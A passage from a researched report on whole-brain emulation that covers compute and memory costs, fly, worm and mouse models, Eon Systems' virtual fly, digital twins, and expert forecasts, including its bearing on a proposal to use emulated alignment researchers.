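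That seems right about the equations, but each neuron also needs its own values, which are hard to obtain. Many different sets of values can produce the same recorded activity, so experimenters need to stimulate neurons and observe the effects, in addition to recording their activity. They can do very little of either in people. Probes inserted during brain surgery have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a human brain.

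Builders of a human emulation would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure. There is some evidence that this can work. In one study of mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. Researchers hope to find many more such relationships in small animals, where they can measure both structure and activity, and then apply them to larger brains. No one knows whether relationships learned in a fish would hold in a person.

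The slow rules are the update rules, on which learning depends. Over minutes to hours, synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on how the neurons on either side have fired. Over days to weeks, some synapses disappear and new ones form. Networks of reacting proteins inside the cell control these changes, and sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect them.

Nobody can watch synapses change across a whole brain. Scanning kills the tissue, so scientists can image each synapse only once, which makes it hard to work out the rules that govern the changes. They can measure neurons repeatedly in a dish, but those neurons may not change as they would in a brain.

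Most demonstrations so far omit the update rules and keep the long-term strength of every synapse fixed. According to a guess in the memo, a human emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It might recognize a face or answer a question, since both depend mostly on connections that already exist, but it could not read a paper in the morning and use it in the afternoon. Its operators could restart it as often as they liked and might get a useful first reaction each time. It would still be of limited use for alignment research, which consists largely of building on one's own earlier results.

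The memo proposes finding the update rules by growing human neurons from stem cells, stimulating each one in a known way, and then preserving it to see what has changed inside. Each measurement would cost $30–100, and a new batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of a scan. A hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

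The price of each measurement can be estimated fairly well from existing laboratory costs, but the number of measurements needed is almost pure guesswork. Scientists needed about a hundred recordings to work out how the timing of signals changes one type of synapse, and models of a single chemical pathway have taken thousands of measurements. The brain has somewhere between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron, and nobody has tried to work out the full update rules for even one. A million measurements might be enough if scientists could study each type separately, but even a hundred million might be too few if the rules depend on which other neurons are nearby and what state they are in.

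Computer simulation is the other option. In a 2025 study, researchers simulated about a thousand molecules in one dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron that receives signals. Simulating ten seconds took about 2,400 processor-hours. Learning unfolds over minutes or hours and involves many more kinds of molecule, so the memo's author estimates that one useful simulated measurement would cost between $20,000 and $2 million. Researchers might need ten to a hundred times fewer simulations than preserved neurons, because a simulation shows every step of the process and a preserved neuron shows only the end. Even so, laboratory experiments are currently much cheaper. Better algorithms could reverse that, and very capable AI might well find them.

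### From operations to chips

Estimates of the computing power needed to run an emulation usually start from a moderately detailed model by Zanichelli and colleagues. It divides each neuron into five compartments, applies the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to each, and gives every synapse a memory of recent signals. The program updates the whole model 10,000 times per simulated second. Each synapse needs about 8 operations per update, or 80,000 a second, and the memo's author assumes 170 trillion synapses. Adding the neurons' small share brings the total to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

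The memo then converts this into a number of Nvidia H100s, standard AI processors that can each do about 67 trillion operations per second of the type that brain models need. The H100 also has circuits that do the large matrix multiplications in AI models much faster, but brain models cannot use them. The table gives the steps.

| Step | Operations per second | H100 chips needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
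| Update every synapse 10,000 times a second | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 209,000 for the arithmetic, about 900,000 to move the data | Known equations; the level of detail is a choice |
| Add long-term changes at synapses | 3 × 10¹⁹ | about 450,000 for the arithmetic | A rough doubling |
| Update synapses only when a signal arrives, and store numbers less precisely | 6 × 10¹⁷ | about 5,000 for the arithmetic, 40,000 for memory | Tests on single chips, extrapolated to thousands |
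| Delete the weakest synapses | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁷ | 10,000–20,000 for memory | Untested in detailed brain models |

The third step saves the most computation. Neurons in the cortex typically fire only one to five times a second, so a program that recalculates each synapse 10,000 times a second does nearly all of that work when no signal has arrived. It can instead wait for a signal and then calculate in one step how the synapse has changed since the last one. In principle this cuts the computation for synapses by a factor of several hundred. The memo estimates only a 10- to 50-fold reduction overall, because the neurons themselves still need constant updating and because graphics processors are inefficient at fetching data scattered around their memory. Nobody has tested the method across tens of thousands of chips.

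After that, memory is the limit. The state of every synapse has to be available at all times, even when it is idle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs 1–3 petabytes, and the memo's estimate is 3–5 petabytes if the synapses can learn. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so three petabytes would need 37,500 chips and five would need 62,500.

The memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips is therefore optimistic by its own figures. The top of the range corresponds to the bottom of the memory estimate, and the central figure of 20,000 assumes that operators can delete a large share of the synapses without harm. They would delete the weakest ones, which probably matter least. But this is an odd way to save memory in a project meant to preserve one person's character, and it would need testing for the subtle changes that are hardest to detect.

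Newer hardware helps more. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 10,400 of these GPUs would hold three petabytes without any deletions. The El Capitan supercomputer already has 5.4 petabytes of memory and, in theory, enough speed for the leaner version of the model. A machine that could run a finished emulation probably exists today.

Other inputs could raise the total substantially. The number of synapses, unlike the number of neurons, does not come from actual counts. Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. Their most precise figure, 164 trillion, is for the neocortex alone, so 170 trillion for the whole brain looks low. Memory grows in proportion to the number of synapses, so 1,000 trillion would require nearly six times as many chips. The model also omits glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and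 the chemicals that alter the behavior of whole regions at once. A faithful copy may also need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five. Nobody knows yet whether an emulation needs any of these additions.

### Speed and price

At the common cloud price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, so one emulation running day and night would cost about $350 million a year.

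The memo estimates that an emulation could think at most about five times faster than a person. The program works in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. Each step can take 100 microseconds at normal speed, but only 20 at five times that speed. With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs 11 microseconds per step for the arithmetic alone, so a fivefold speedup leaves 9 microseconds for passing signals between chips. A tenfold speedup is impossible because the whole step would have to take 10 microseconds, which is less than the arithmetic needs.

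That ceiling depends on the budget. With twice as many chips, each would do half the arithmetic, so an emulation that cost twice as much might run somewhat faster. A firmer limit is near a hundred times human speed, because each step would then last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

At five times human speed, $40,000 buys five hours of thought, or $8,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional. The chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, assuming each copy needs 8 to 16 chips. By the memo's estimate, an AI can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours and cost about a million times as much. This exaggerates the gap, since current models often do extensive hidden reasoning before they write anything. But even if that reasoning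 made the AI a hundred times more expensive, the emulation would still cost about ten thousand times as much.

At about $350 million a year each, emulations would be too expensive for ordinary work. Alignment research is different if the people in charge are willing to pay more for researchers they trust. Ten emulations would cost about $3.5 billion a year, a small sum beside the hundreds of billions that companies now spend on AI. A thousand copies of one researcher would cost $350 billion a year and need 20 million chips, about half of the memo's forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026. The first emulations could plausibly form a small team, but not the huge workforce that makes copying attractive.

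A small team of emulated researchers also has to be better than a small team of living ones. If the emulations are ordinary copies, their employer pays at least forty times the normal wage for people who think up to five times faster and never need to sleep. The extra cost makes more sense if running on a computer lets them become much more capable.

### Hanson's cheap, fast emulations

The economist Robin Hanson imagined a very different future in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he assumed that emulations arrive before comparable AI and that employers can copy them at will. In his scenario, competition among the copies pushes wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware, and most emulations are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. A typical emulation thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy doubles every month or so.

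At a thousand times human speed, each step in the current kind of model would last a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels 30 metres in that time, less than the length of a large data center. Simply adding more of today's chips therefore cannot produce the world Hanson describes. This does not refute him, because he had later and more specialized machines in mind.

Price is a less fundamental obstacle, because computing gets cheaper. Running costs would have to fall about 200-fold before an emulation at normal speed cost as much as a senior professional. Memory is the limiting factor, and between 2004 and 2024 the memory of leading supercomputers grew only 540-fold, while their processing power grew about 42,000-fold. If memory per dollar improved at the same rate as supercomputer memory, a 200-fold fall in running costs would take about 17 years.

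The more serious problem for Hanson's picture is that his emulations dominate the economy because nothing else can do their jobs, while the memo's author expects AI to do those jobs first and to stay ahead. Evolution had to build brains from slow, wet components, and much of what brains do has nothing to do with abstract thought. Engineers who design an AI for a particular task don't have to copy any of that. If this is right, mass-produced emulations will never be the cheapest source of intellectual work, and they will be built only if somebody wants them for another reason.

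### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, might bring the price down much faster. An emulation could be distilled whole or region by region. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, several hundred times fewer than even the leaner version of the detailed model requires. A distilled network might also consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do best. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on these. In the best case, one chip could replace 20,000, and a distilled researcher would cost a few dollars an hour.

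However, Carlsmith's number is an estimate of the computing needed to do what a brain can do. It does not show that a network of that size could reproduce a particular person. According to the memo, distillation could probably capture the next few seconds of someone's behavior at a reasonable cost. Capturing how their beliefs change over a year may require examples of the emulation living through years. At five times human speed, each of those years would take about ten weeks and cost $70 million. Collecting these examples would also mean putting a person through years of experience to generate training data, which many people would consider wrong.

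A distilled copy would also lose much of what was supposed to make an emulation trustworthy. A small network trained only to match outputs would be a simulation of the person. It might match the person's behavior in every test its trainers ran and still behave differently in a situation they had not thought of, a problem developers of ordinary AI systems already have.

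## Experiments on worms, flies and mice

The evidence on whether a copied brain would work comes from small animals, because scientists can compare a model with the living creature. Nobody has yet emulated a whole animal, and some of the best-publicized attempts involved less testing than others.

### The worm

*C. elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons by the usual count. In 1986 a team published a wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system after fifteen years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons through printed micrographs with colored pens. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which let electrical current pass directly from one neuron to the next. It combines pieces of five worms. Scientists have since mapped about ten individuals.

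Forty years after the first map, no model behaves like a whole worm. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, simulates a body that can crawl, but signals run only from the neurons to the muscles, so the simulated worm cannot sense the results of its movements.

BAAIWorm, from 2024, closes that loop. Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as a significant advance. It represents 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The simulated worm swims towards food in a zigzag pattern, as a real worm does. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrode recordings and assigned values to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They had no measurements of how strongly each synapse acts, so they adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living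 worms. The resemblance is close, but it is weak evidence that the synapses are right, because they tuned the model to produce it and many other settings might have matched the same recordings.

Better measurements are hard to get. Electrodes can record only one or a few worm neurons at a time, and the worm must be immobilized and partly dissected. Microscopes can follow more neurons in a moving worm, but one of the larger studies recorded only about 150, for 16 minutes per animal, at fewer than two images a second.

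A complete set of synapse strengths would still leave out signals that bypass the synapses. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate worm neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring diagram would predict. Much of the difference came from neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift between cells without a synapse. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them.

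Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT who works on worm emulation, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He seems to be right about the worm. But the worm may be an unusually bad case for inferring function from wiring, because most of its neurons probably don't fire pulses and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses. A fly has more neurons, but they behave more like ours.

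Some researchers train artificial neural networks on recordings of worms' neural activity, without using the wiring diagram. A 2024 project pooled data from 284 worms and could predict about the next 20 seconds of activity. Its scaling results imply that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the model would only predict activity in an undisturbed worm, and it would not include a body or represent what the worm senses.

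### Running the fly's wiring diagram

The best evidence that wiring matters comes from the fruit fly. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published its connectome of a female fly's brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, describes a running model with 127,400 neurons built from that connectome.

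Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule. It rests at −52 millivolts. When a neuron connected to it fires, its voltage begins to move 1.8 milliseconds later. The size of the effect is proportional to the number of synapses between the two cells, and the direction depends on which neurotransmitter the sending neuron probably releases. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Otherwise it drifts back to rest. In symbols,

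dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

where v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage and T is 20 milliseconds. The input g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse that an arriving pulse crosses, then fades within several milliseconds. It follows from these values that a single pulse would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Usually several inputs have to combine.

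The team took all the other constants from earlier studies of flies and adjusted only the 0.275. They did not train the model on behavior or on recordings of brain activity.

To test the model, the team activated its sugar-sensing taste neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with. When the taste neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100. The shuffling kept the same overall mix of strong and weak connections, so MN9's response depended on the fly's particular wiring.

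The researchers also tested the model against living flies. They bred flies in which light would activate one type of neuron, and did this for 106 types. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, four made the fly lift its proboscis.

Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of 164 predictions of various kinds agreed with experiments. This figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because 106 of the predictions came from one experiment on which types of neuron affect the proboscis, and most types don't. Guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106. Without that experiment, accuracy was 84 percent, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

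The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would make MN9 less active, though they could not silence it when the sugar signal was strong. This was new, because biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. Consistent with the prediction, activating the neurons in living flies stopped many of them from reaching for weak sugar water but not for strong.

The model can also reveal things that are hard to see from the map. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect to a neuron involved in grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses activated the grooming neuron, although the connections suggest that both would. Recordings from living flies confirmed the model's result. The reason may be that three other neurons block the second group's signal, but the team had not yet tested this in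 flies.

Some of the failures have known causes. No neuron in the model fires unless something activates it, so the model cannot represent a circuit that works by releasing a neuron from constant inhibition. One type of neuron that the model got wrong appears to communicate through neuropeptides, as many worm neurons do. The model also has no internal states such as hunger, so it simulates a starving fly and a full one identically. The strengths of its connections never change, so it cannot learn that a smell means food.

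Feeding was also a favorable case. The researchers chose it partly because the taste inputs and motor outputs both lie inside the mapped brain and years of experiments had already identified many of the neurons involved. The path from a taste to a movement is short, which is presumably much less true of thinking.

### Training a model to fill in what the map omits

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took a different approach to the unknown values. They modeled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, which contains 64 types of cell and tens of thousands of neurons. They took the connections between neurons from the connectome, then trained the network to detect motion. The training determined 734 values that the connectome doesn't provide.

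The trained network matched real recordings from dozens of experiments, none of which had been used to train it. This suggests that researchers can learn much about how a circuit's neurons behave from its wiring and purpose. That is good news for emulation, since nobody can measure every neuron in a large brain.

But the method requires knowing what a circuit is for. Detecting motion is a well-defined task that a computer can score. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge will be to extend such results to the whole brain, where scientists don't know what most circuits do. Nobody could write down the task that a person's prefrontal cortex performs. The model's builders also made a standard circuit by sampling many repeats of the same pattern, so the model doesn't copy any one fly's vision.

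### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked around a sandpit, stopped to clean itself and ate a piece of banana while dots representing its brain flickered alongside. A few days later its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the claim.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it worked. Philip Shiu is on the team, and the brain is essentially his 2024 model. It runs in a loop with NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly:

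1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar activates taste neurons, for instance, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few output neurons that the team selected by hand. Two of them steer, another sets walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
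4. The body acts on these commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

The brain model issues commands like "forward" or "left", and a separate controller, trained to imitate the walk of real flies, works out what each leg should do. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, do that work, but Eon's fly has none of these neurons. The visual activity in the video came from Lappalainen's model, and Eon describes it as "decorative" because it had little influence on behavior.

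The critics argued that the video revealed almost nothing about the brain, because the body already had controllers for walking and grooming. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that replacing the connectome with a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, adds that these controllers would turn even random signals into plausible steps.

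The critics are right about the video, but their argument doesn't apply to Shiu's earlier results, which came from testing the brain model, without a virtual body, against living flies. Eon could have answered part of the criticism by shuffling the connections, as Shiu's team had done in 2024, and checking whether the virtual fly still found its food, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

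Within days of the release of a new fly connectome in September 2026, hobbyist programmers had connected it to video games (Leong 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). One fed frames from the shooting game Doom into the sensory neurons and used the network's activity to control the player. Another used it to steer Super Mario, who ran into walls. This seems to be evidence mainly that one can attach a connectome to almost any set of controls and get something that looks like behavior, though Leong takes it as a sign of how useful the map is.

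Eon Systems was much more careful in its technical account than on social media. There it says that the model largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal state, and that it uses only a handful of output neurons where a real fly has more than 1,000. It adds that the 15-millisecond cycle may be too slow for some behaviors. The team had to choose how strongly each output neuron should affect the body, and it calls these choices somewhat arbitrary. It also says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

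Andregg defended the word "uploaded" by saying that uploading comes in levels. That is reasonable in principle, and emulations will probably improve by degrees. But *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that, by this definition, any brain model that uses anatomical data is a partial upload, including Shiu's model before Eon gave it a body. "Uploaded" would then no longer distinguish a copy of an animal from a model of its species.

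### What would count as an upload

The Carboncopies Foundation wants researchers to judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's, including when the animal isn't doing anything in particular. If an emulation found food faster than the real fly, that would not count in its favor. The foundation admits that the field has no agreed list of criteria, but it proposes three questions.

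One question is whether the copy has a working internal compass. Flies have a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves as the fly turns, and the patch's position indicates which way the fly is facing. This may not be very hard to reproduce, since Shiu and colleagues cite an earlier model, built from similar simple neurons, that did it.

The foundation also asks whether the copy's behavior changes with its internal state, as a fly's does when it is hungry or ready to mate. A model without hormones or neuropeptides will probably do poorly on this measure.

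The hardest question is whether the emulation carries the memories, or at least the synapse strengths, of a particular animal. An experimenter could train a fly to avoid an odor that most flies like, then preserve and map its brain, and see whether the emulation avoids the odor too. Ideally, this would be done with many flies trained on different odors, by people who don't know which fly learned what. None of the fly models described here has been tested this way, although this test is the closest to what the AI safety proposal needs.

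*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* sets a more general standard. An uploaded fly should be able to do everything the original could, for as long as it is run, and should react to new situations as the original would have. That is the right goal, but it is difficult to test because the original is dead by the time the copy exists. Scientists would have to compare the copy with living relatives and with records of the original.

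Zanichelli and colleagues instead judge a model by what it contains. Their "minimal brain emulation" needs an accurate connectome, varied cell types, neurons divided into compartments, interacting systems of chemical signals, and connections that can grow and disappear. It should also cover roughly the whole body. Shiu's model meets the wiring requirement but few of the others. The list may be too strict, since a simpler model that passed the odor test would seem to have copied something important about the fly.

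### New maps of flies and fish

Eon's model has no nerve cord, but a map of one is now available. In June 2026 researchers published a connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 160,000 neurons. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) reports that local circuits in the body parts involved, rather than a central hub in the brain, control many of the fly's behaviors. A model of the brain alone therefore lacks much of what produces behavior, and adding a trained walking controller hides the gap.

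*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, presents the equivalent map of a male. The map has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone*, Google's account of the project (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). Producing the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor.

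With complete maps of two flies, scientists can begin to see how much individuals differ. Some differences between the two flies are due to sex, but in regions that are alike in males and females, differences should reflect the individual animals and errors in the maps. Researchers need to distinguish individual variation from mapping errors before they can claim to have copied an individual. Even in the worm, whose nervous system varies unusually little, 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between animals of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much of that variation affects behavior.

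Larval zebrafish are a promising next step because they are vertebrates with transparent brains, so researchers can watch most of their 100,000 or so neurons at once under a microscope. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem and built a simple model from the map. The model predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. This is further evidence that wiring determines a good deal of what neurons do, but the model captured only what the fish had in common.

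Google and its partners have also released a preliminary dataset containing recordings of one larval fish's brain activity and a map of the same fish's wiring, made afterwards. Such paired data are extremely rare. Researchers can use them to test whether a model built from one animal's wiring predicts that animal's activity better than it predicts another's, which would be a first step towards copying an individual.

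Researchers have also made some progress on learning. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a map of part of its hindbrain with other data. They say it produced the most complete mechanistic account so far of learning in a vertebrate brain. The study covers only one circuit, which predicts sensory signals, but it shows that a static map can help explain how a brain changes.

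### Large simulations of mouse and human brains

Bigger models tend to use less of the brain's actual wiring. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Its builders used databases of cell types and of connections between regions, because no mouse connectome exists. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, called it "a technical milestone" that gives confidence in larger models. The project showed that a computer can run a detailed model of this size, but not that the model does what a mouse's cortex does.

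Fudan University's human-scale simulation is larger still and is even less informative about individual neurons. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) divided an MRI scan of one of the paper's authors into about 24,000 small blocks. They estimated how likely neurons in each block were to connect to those in every other block, then drew individual connections at random using those probabilities. They then adjusted synapse strengths until the model's predicted blood-oxygen signal matched the one in the scan.

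At rest, the model matched the scan very closely, with an average correlation of 0.93. But the team had fitted a much smaller model, with 200 million neurons, or one for every 430 in the brain, and found that larger versions produced nearly the same signal. Comparison with the scan therefore can't show whether the full-sized model's individual neurons are right.

The researchers also tested the model on a task in which the man rated pictures from 0 to 10. They estimated the input to his visual cortex from his scans and fed it to the model. Activity in the model's main visual area then correlated almost perfectly with his, as expected, but the average correlation across the brain was only 0.52. The ratings they derived from the simulated activity correlated at 0.575 with his real ones, which accounts for about a third of the variation. That is better than chance, but the model is still far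 from making those judgments for the same reasons he did.

### Digital twins

Several teams are now trying to predict brain activity without reproducing the brain's wiring, by training AI models on recordings of neurons. They call such a model a digital twin. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes one for the visual cortex of mice. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere recorded neurons while mice watched film clips, and the trained model could predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new images and videos.

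A start-up called Exin automated more of the process by letting the AI model Claude Opus 5 run experiments on a single mouse over three nights, according to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*, a Chinese news report from December 2026. Before each sound or image, the AI predicted the mouse's reaction, and afterwards it corrected its model. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night alone. The predictions improved each night, but Exin's chief executive said it was still hard to predict individual responses or to generalize to new kinds of stimulus.

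The most ambitious human version is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. The main instrument measures blood flow and oxygen, and magnetic recordings add better timing, but neither method can distinguish individual neurons.

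Neuroscientists disagree about how much such models will explain. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes disagreement over whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. The first question matters more for brain emulation, because a twin trained on recordings is a simulation, with the same weakness in new situations as a language model trained on someone's diary.

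Unlike the fly models, digital twins are trained on particular individuals. Shiu's model gets behavior from the actual wiring, and it made correct predictions about experiments nobody had done, but it represents a generic fly that never gets hungry and never learns. A human emulation would need to get behavior from the wiring and also match a particular person, in a brain with about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The wiring seems to contain enough information to make that worth attempting. An experiment on trained flies could begin to show, fairly cheaply, whether it also contains a person's memories and values in a form that scientists could read.

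## Surveys and forecasts of when it could happen

Published forecasts for the first human brain emulation range from the early 2030s to the twenty-second century. Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions, so the wording of each question matters nearly as much as the year given.

### The survey of neuroscientists

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The other 279 came from the abstract lists of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The team emailed more than 4,000 people and offered $75 gift cards to the memory specialists and $20 gift cards to the rest, but only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the others responded. Only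 230 people finished the survey, and the questions about dates came near the end, so probably fewer than 312 people answered them.

The researchers defined a whole brain emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell their behavior apart. They asked when someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of a worm emulation by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For a human, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2075 and a 90 percent chance by 2200.

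Respondents had to pick from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137. Only about one in ten respondents gave human brain emulation less than a 10 percent chance of ever happening.

The survey also covered whether a dead brain contains enough information to be emulated. Respondents considered an animal's brain that had been preserved under ideal conditions and mapped in detail by scientists who knew how its neurons behave only from studying other members of the species. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that an emulation built from this information could, in theory, reproduce the animal's long-term memory behavior. The median rose to 62 percent if the scientists had also recorded that animal's own brain cells. The lower figure is the relevant one for a human volunteer because comprehensive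 recordings of a living human brain seem out of reach.

Answers varied widely around these medians. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some long-term memories from a preserved brain, the median probability was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. About 70 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of synapses. They disagreed more about whether a static map would be enough to read those memories, and nearly half said scientists might also need to measure the brain's changing activity.

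CryoDAO, a research association that funds cryopreservation work, paid for the survey. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also disclose in their preprint that McKenzie works for a brain preservation organization and that Kendziorra runs a company that preserves people after death. Both would presumably welcome early dates, so their interests don't explain a median as late as 2125. The invitation email mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many people responded because they already had strong views on emulation.

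### People who expect it sooner

Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation. He expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish within three to eight years, and of a mouse in the 2030s. He bases these dates on conversations with dozens of experts and on trends in the technology. He says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would push human emulation towards the end of the century. Even with these delays, he is more optimistic than the median neuroscientist, who gave human emulation a 10 percent chance by 2075.

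The Allen Institute's estimate of "a few decades" comes from an article about the 2025 report that Schons led, and the article gives the same three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. The estimate therefore isn't really independent of the report.

Eon Systems, the start-up behind the virtual fly, has much earlier targets. It plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about 2028, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross expects people to be able to move their minds to the cloud in five to ten years, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). Eon was raising money at the time.

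The time needed for mapping alone makes the mouse target look unrealistic. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* compares the target with a project that spent nine years mapping part of a mouse's visual system. The project covered about one of the brain's 500 cubic millimetres, and Schons says the proofreading is still unfinished. A US National Institutes of Health program aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033.

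Some people also say Sandberg estimated a 50% chance by 2064. That date is hard to assess without knowing the assumptions behind it, but it falls between Schons's date and the neuroscientists'.

### Why the dates differ

Eon can set early targets partly because it has a low standard for success. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the virtual fly "a real uploaded animal" but also said that it could not form long-term memories. A mouse built to that standard would fail the neuroscientists' definition, because a mouse that never learns is easy to tell from one that does. So even if Eon announces an emulated mouse in 2028, most neuroscientists could reasonably say that it doesn't count as one.

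Schons's standard is stricter than Eon's, but his date is for emulating a generic human, whereas the survey's definition requires the emulation to match a particular person. He calls copying a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder". Emulating an alignment researcher would require that step, so the survey's definition is closer to what the safety proposal needs.

Funding probably explains some of the difference too. Schons's date for small animals depends on an investment of around $100 million, and the later stages would cost far more. The survey question did not specify a budget, so a respondent who assumed neuroscience would keep its present funding would give a later date than one who pictured a project on the scale of the Moon landings.

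Schons expects AI to speed up some of the work enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work involves handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. The survey question did not mention AI, so we can't tell how much AI help the respondents had in mind.

### Forecasts of advanced AI

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its timelines on 10 November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human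 experts at virtually every task before 2028.

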